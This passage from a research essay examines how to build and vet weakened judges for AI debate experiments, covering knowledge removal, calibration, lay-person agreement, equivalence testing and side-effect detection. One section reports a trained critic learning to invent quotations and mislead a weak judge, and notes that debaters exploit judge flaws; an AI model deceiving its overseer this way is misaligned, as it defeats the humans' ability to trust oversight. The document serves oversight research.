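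The smaller judge usually made another kind of error, a failure of reasoning. In about 80% of its new errors, it confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion. In the drug debate, for example, a judge could confirm that a trial had 400 patients and take this as support for the claim that the drug is safe.

The small judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% with one question could be chance, but the rise to 26.1% with two questions is less likely to be. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that more checking helps, because if the true error rate were still 5.3%, 39 debates would contain no errors about 12% of the time.

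Both judges were equally ignorant at the start, since nobody had heard of these continents. Without fact-checking, the larger one was right 98.1% of the time and the smaller one 81.4%. That 17-point gap comes entirely from differences in ability. Collateral loss could open the same kind of gap between a medical judge and an equally ignorant lay person.

An accuracy of 98.1% is suspiciously high for a judge that knew nothing about the subject. The dishonest debaters may have been unconvincing, or the correct answers may have looked more plausible from the start. The experiment didn't test how well the judge chose between the answers without a debate, so it's unclear how much the debate contributed.

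Unlike unlearning and filtering, inventing a world leaves the judge's weights alone, so the judge keeps all of its arithmetic, reading and general knowledge. The experimenter can also be sure that the judge was never trained on the subject. Inventing a world also takes much less compute than training a filtered model from scratch.

But the judge lacks information rather than expertise, as in the hidden-passage experiments. It has never heard of this blockade, but it knows what blockades, tolls and iron are, and why losing trade hurts a state. A lay person in the drug debate lacks the corresponding medical concepts. Knowledge removal is the only one of these methods that tries to take away expertise, which is also why it is more likely to damage other capabilities.

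An experimenter could try to narrow this gap by inventing a science instead of a history, with made-up organs, measurements and rules connecting them. The judge would then have to learn from the debaters that a rise in one substance means a certain organ is failing. But it could still reason by analogy from its ordinary knowledge of biology, which might help it more than a lay person's knowledge would. The invented science would also be far simpler than medicine if it had to fit on a page.

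### Whether a damaged judge gives a conservative test

An experimenter might defend a damaged judge by arguing that it makes the test harder. If debate helps a judge that often fails to follow the argument, it should help a competent lay person at least as much. On this view, collateral loss can make debate look less helpful than it would be for a lay person, but not more helpful.

The first case supports this. When a lost judge is equally accurate in both protocols, debate's advantage is

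c(q_debate − q_consultancy).

If debate's advantage is positive at c = 0.4, the bracket must be positive, and the advantage at c = 0.7 must be larger. More generally, lowering c understates debate's advantage only if debate helps a judge that follows the arguments more than it helps one that does not. An experimenter can make this condition more likely to hold by assigning the consultant's answer at random, randomising the order of the debaters and requiring a verdict every time.

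Even then, the argument assumes that damage lowers c by the same amount in both protocols and doesn't change q. The model and human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment differed in more than c, and debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for the less accurate model judges than for people. Debate did help people in that experiment, so a positive result from such a judge is some evidence that debate would also help people, but it would have been a poor estimate of how much debate helped them.

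*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a result that fits the defence even less well. One model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic attacks it, and a weaker model judges. In a longer version, the first model also replies to the critic. When the judge was weakened by switching off its reasoning, the reply kept its verdicts reliable for longer during training and improved the final solutions. With the normal judge, the reply brought no benefit in preliminary experiments, because the judge was already doing well. Someone who had tested only the weakened judge would have recommended an extra round that the normal judge didn't need.

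The weakened judge was also easy to fool. In the version without a reply, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim that the first model had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. When an experiment trains its debaters, they adapt to the judge's flaws. A debater trained against a judge that fails on certain medical terms might learn to use those terms whenever it is losing. The damage would then distort the result more as training continued, and it could favour either protocol.

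The defence also applies only to positive results. If a damaged judge shows no benefit from debate, the protocol may be useless, or the judge may be like Gemma 7B. If consultancy does better than debate, the judge may be deferring to a consultant that is usually right. An experimenter who wants to rule out a protocol, or choose between two, has to know how often the judge could not follow the arguments.

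## How to check that a judge lacks only the subject

Several tests together come closer than any single score to showing how often a judge loses track of a medical debate, because each test exposes a different fault.

| Test | What a good judge does | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions from memory (closed-book) | Scores about as well as lay people | Leftover knowledge, or suppressed answers |
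| Medical questions with a text that contains the answer (open-book) | Scores about as well as lay people who have the text | Inability to read medical text |
| Adjacent subjects, such as general biology | Keeps at least what lay people know | Removal that spread too far |
| Logic puzzles in medical words that need no medical facts | Does as well as on the same puzzles in everyday words | A reaction to medical vocabulary |
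| Confidence compared with accuracy | Is unsure about medicine and no worse calibrated elsewhere | Confident errors |
| Agreement with lay people on each question | Finds the same questions hard | A lay person's score made up of different mistakes |

Researchers have given closed-book, open-book and adjacent-subject tests to unlearned or filtered models. The puzzles and the question-by-question comparison come from work with other aims, so using them to vet a debate judge is an inference. The adjacent-subject tests also need some questions with written answers, since multiple-choice scores can miss gaps in knowledge.

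### Ignorance or suppression

A judge can fail a closed-book test because it does not know the answer or because it has learned to avoid giving it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught small models the birth cities of invented people and then made them unlearn some of those people. One comparison model never saw facts about the people to be unlearned. In others, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so those layers still encoded the facts. The models with frozen layers gave the right city about as rarely as the never-taught model, and rewording the questions did not distinguish them either.

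The probability of the right city did separate the never-taught model from the unlearned ones. A model that was never taught about a person should not give their true birthplace a lower probability than other cities. On GPT-2, the average log-probability of the right city was −9.0 in the never-taught model, but about −33 and −36 after two runs of negative preference optimisation.

A judge that suppresses right answers would start a debate biased against the truth. On two-option questions about a blood-pressure drug, an ignorant judge should give the right answer a probability of about 50% on average. If the average is 20%, the honest debater has to overcome a bias that a lay person would not have. The experimenter should therefore check the probability of each option as well as the letter the judge chooses.

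### Puzzles that need the words but not the facts

A test puzzle might read, "Every patient whose creatinine rose stopped taking the drug. Maria did not stop taking the drug. Did her creatinine rise?" The answer is no, and a reader can work that out without knowing what creatinine is. A second version could use late trains and missed ferries, and a third could use invented words.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) uses a similar design for 160 logical arguments, replacing meaningful words with terms such as "blargs" and "zimons". If a judge fails all three versions of the creatinine puzzle, its logic is damaged. If it fails only the medical version, medical words are probably disrupting it, as they do after RMU. If it fails both the medical and the invented versions, that suggests it has trouble with any unfamiliar word.

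The same study labels each conclusion as believable or not, separately from whether it follows from the premises. Such labels offer another way to test a judge for leftover knowledge. A judge that knows no medicine should do equally well whether a valid conclusion is medically true or false. If it does worse on the false ones, it probably still has some medical knowledge.

Writing enough puzzles by hand would be slow, but *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a formal database of a field's concepts. The method keeps the field's real terms, states the background knowledge explicitly and checks the answers with a logic program. The paper also warns that puzzles written by a language model may contain the reasoning errors they are meant to detect.

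### Confidence

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The experimenter sorts answers into groups by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Intact models are not perfectly calibrated. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports errors of 0.144 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.077 for Gemma4-31B-Base before any correction, so the fair comparison for a judge is its own unaltered version. Those figures come from only 200 test statements and are rough.

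Calibration should be measured separately on medicine and on other subjects. In *Delete and Retain* (2025), a document classifier unlearned one category of documents. It then assigned documents from that category to other categories with high confidence, while its confidence on the remaining categories hardly changed. A judge with this fault would look well calibrated overall but be confidently wrong in medical debates.

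### Agreement with lay people on each question

Suppose a lay person and a judge each answer 60% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of the questions (0.6² + 0.4²). If they get the same questions wrong, the figure is 100%.

He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, measure this kind of similarity with a model from educational testing. It gives the probability that person i answers question j correctly as

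P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − b_j)),

where θ_i is the person's ability and b_j is the question's difficulty. They estimate the difficulties once from people's answers and once from language models' answers, then correlate the two sets. To show why average scores are not enough, they took 150 pupils' results on 50 mathematics questions and shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every pupil kept the same score, but the correlation between the original and shuffled difficulties was only 0.07.

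The correlation doesn't measure how well each group does overall. In simulations, two groups of different ability had a correlation of about 0.95 when the same questions were hard for both, so an experimenter also needs each group's average score.

This method requires a group of models, but an experimenter may have only one judge. A simpler version would correlate the probability the judge gives each right answer with the share of lay people who chose it. The correlation between two halves of the lay sample would show how high a correlation to expect between the judge and lay people. Recruiting lay people is the main expense, since He-Yueya and colleagues needed at least 150 pupils for stable difficulty estimates in mathematics.

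### Separating missing knowledge from general damage

Comparing the medical judge with the unaltered model shows how far each score fell but not why. Two more controls would help, though using them for a debate judge is again an inference. One is a model with an unrelated subject, such as law, removed by the same procedure. The other is a smaller intact model with the same general scores as the medical judge.

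The accuracies below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Test | Unaltered | Medicine removed | Law removed | Smaller, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, closed-book | 85% | 32% | 81% | 66% |
| Medicine, open-book | 95% | 78% | 91% | 90% |
| General biology | 82% | 67% | 78% | 70% |
| Everyday arithmetic | 90% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Logic puzzles, everyday words | 88% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
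| Logic puzzles, medical words | 88% | 68% | 82% | 81% |

Arithmetic scores fell by six points whichever subject was removed, so the removal procedure itself probably caused the loss. Biology scores fell by 15 points when medicine was removed and by four when law was removed. The extra 11 points are specific to removing medicine and could be due to missing knowledge, because biology and medicine share many facts.

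The medical-word puzzles require no medical facts, so missing facts can't explain the judge's lower scores on them. Removing medical knowledge lowered those scores by 14 points more than removing legal knowledge did, which suggests that medical vocabulary triggers the damage. The open-book result also suggests this. The smaller model has the same general scores as the judge but can still read medical text, so general weakness alone doesn't explain the judge's difficulty with it.

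The comparison is fair only if both removals are about equally strong. Medical and legal writing also both contain arguments from evidence. If losing either one makes a model worse at weighing evidence, the loss would look like a fault of the removal procedure. Removing a third subject whose texts contain little argument, such as cooking, would help distinguish the two causes.

Kaleem made a related comparison by asking about people whom no model had ever learned about. There was nothing to unlearn about them, yet unlearning still changed the answers. In one run on GPT-2, after negative preference optimisation, the log-probability of the right city was 15.9 lower than the never-taught model's for these people and 23.7 lower for the forgotten ones. About two thirds of the drop was therefore general damage. For RMU on Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 1.2 and 7.8, so most of the drop was specific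 to the forgotten people. Questions about invented drugs could provide the same check for a medical judge.

The tests also need checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes comparing two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find, and comparing models known to differ. The first comparison matters because rounding errors alone can change a model's answers (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, *When LLMs get significantly worse*, 2026).

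Pass marks should come from the scores of a reference model that never learned the unwanted facts. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, retrained models without such facts and tested them against fixed limits on damage and leftover knowledge. The retrained models passed every limit in only one of 45 cases.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a judge's true accuracy on a retained ability falls from 60% to 57%, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the two models answer separate samples of questions, each needs

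n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200.

If both models answer the same questions, the requirement depends on d, the share that one gets right and the other gets wrong:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.03²,

which is about 870 when d is 10%. Around 57 answers would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison wherever possible. Kübler and colleagues test only for a fall, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and reduces the requirement to about 690.

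Kübler and colleagues say a disagreement rate of 10% is typical of compressed models, but removing a subject may change more answers. The two-sided test needs about 1,740 questions if the rate is 20%, and about 2,900 if it is one third, the rate assumed earlier for two separately trained models. A small pilot would give a rough estimate of the disagreement rate.

Several questions about one abstract also provide less information than the same number of questions about different abstracts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this overlap roughly tripled the standard error of a model's score. It would take about nine times as many passages to reach the precision expected if the questions were independent.

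Repeating questions can help when a model's answers vary between attempts. Miller calculates that, in an idealised case, averaging four answers to each question halves the variance of the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that variation between attempts is typically larger than variation from the choice of questions.

Testing many subjects produces false alarms. About three of MMLU's 57 subjects would show a significant change at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

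### Why "no significant drop" does not show equality

If the true drop is three points and the models disagree on 10% of questions, a 200-question test will detect the drop only about 27% of the time. The rest of the time, the experimenter could truthfully report no significant drop.

Identical scores don't prove that two models are the same either. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models had answered different questions correctly.

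An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large to accept. Before testing, the experimenter chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a fall of m or more and a gain of m or more. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m.

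Suppose the margin is three points and the judge's score falls by one point, again with 10% disagreement. With 950 questions, the interval runs from a 2.7-point fall to a 0.7-point gain, which is within the margin and so shows equivalence. With 150 questions, it runs from a 5.2-point fall to a 3.2-point gain, which shows neither a loss nor equivalence.

Singh plans the number of questions with

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × d / m²,

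which gives about 690 here. Each one-sided test then has an 80% chance of succeeding if the true difference is zero. But equivalence requires both to succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 950 questions. If the experimenter cares only about losses, one test is enough and 690 is right. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this a non-inferiority claim. If the judge has really lost one point, even the non-inferiority test needs about 1,550 questions.

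The margin should depend on how much distortion the oversight experiment can tolerate. In the earlier illustration with a randomly assigned consultant, a five-point fall in the share of arguments the judge can follow reduced debate's advantage by one point. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin the data support instead of choosing one, which would be 2.7 points in the 950-question example.

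A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean puzzles. Four models showed significant differences, but none was larger than 4.8 points, within the margin of ten.

Equivalence matters for the removed subject too. Yang and Yeung screened unlearned models for leftover knowledge, and only 28% of the 322 that passed were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

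### Searching for side effects nobody expected

All these tests look for losses that the experimenter has thought of. MNEME, which Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reviving Your MNEME*, searches for others by comparing the internal features of two models:

1. Both models read the same general text, about 200 million tokens, while the tool records their activations at one layer.
2. A relative of the sparse autoencoder breaks both sets of activations into a shared list of around 100,000 features.
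3. The tool estimates how strongly each feature contributes to each model.
4. A language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most, then shortens the description to a label such as "religion".

The features can be specific enough that "statistical significance" has its own, separate from statistics in general. If a medical judge had lost that feature, the experimenter would know to test whether the judge can still tell a real effect from chance.

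Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on three models after RMU had removed the WMDP knowledge. They compared its labels with the MMLU subjects whose scores had fallen and reported accuracies of 92% to 98%, although their abstract gives "up to 95%". Random guessing scored 47%. In another test on a model trained to write insecure code, MNEME identified only 63% of the affected fields.

Kassem and colleagues note that the method finds correlations and can't prove that the intervention caused a change. It also needs access to the models' activations. An experimenter would use it to decide what to test next.

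*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' answers to the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, such as "the altered model gives vaguer answers". Another language model then reads new answers without knowing which model wrote them and scores how well each fits the description. The method keeps a difference only if these scores separate the two models after a correction for the number of differences tested.

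The AUC measures separation as the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means chance-level separation, and 1 means perfect separation. In a trial with 36 personalities, which Pope and colleagues gave a model through its instructions, the pipeline recovered the personality in every run.

They then applied it to a version of Llama2-7B that had unlearned Harry Potter. None of the 135 differences proposed for prompts about personality and values passed, and fewer than one in 15 passed on TruthfulQA. On BOLD, a set of sentence openings largely about named entities, about ten of 50 passed. The altered model more often left blanks, got people's roles wrong or wrote something vague. The effect was mild, with a best AUC of 0.644.

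Removing medicine would be a much broader change. Debates about drugs are also full of named entities, such as medicines, trials and diseases, so even a mild loss of this kind would affect a medical judge where it needs to be reliable.

A low AUC can also hide a rare but serious fault. If a judge wrote gibberish in one answer out of 20 and was otherwise unchanged, the AUC would be at most

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

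The weakest differences that passed on BOLD had an AUC of about 0.57, which would correspond to gibberish in roughly one in seven answers. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline may miss rare failures and that its findings depend on the prompts. The prompts for a medical judge should therefore include excerpts from medical debates, and someone should read a sample of the answers.
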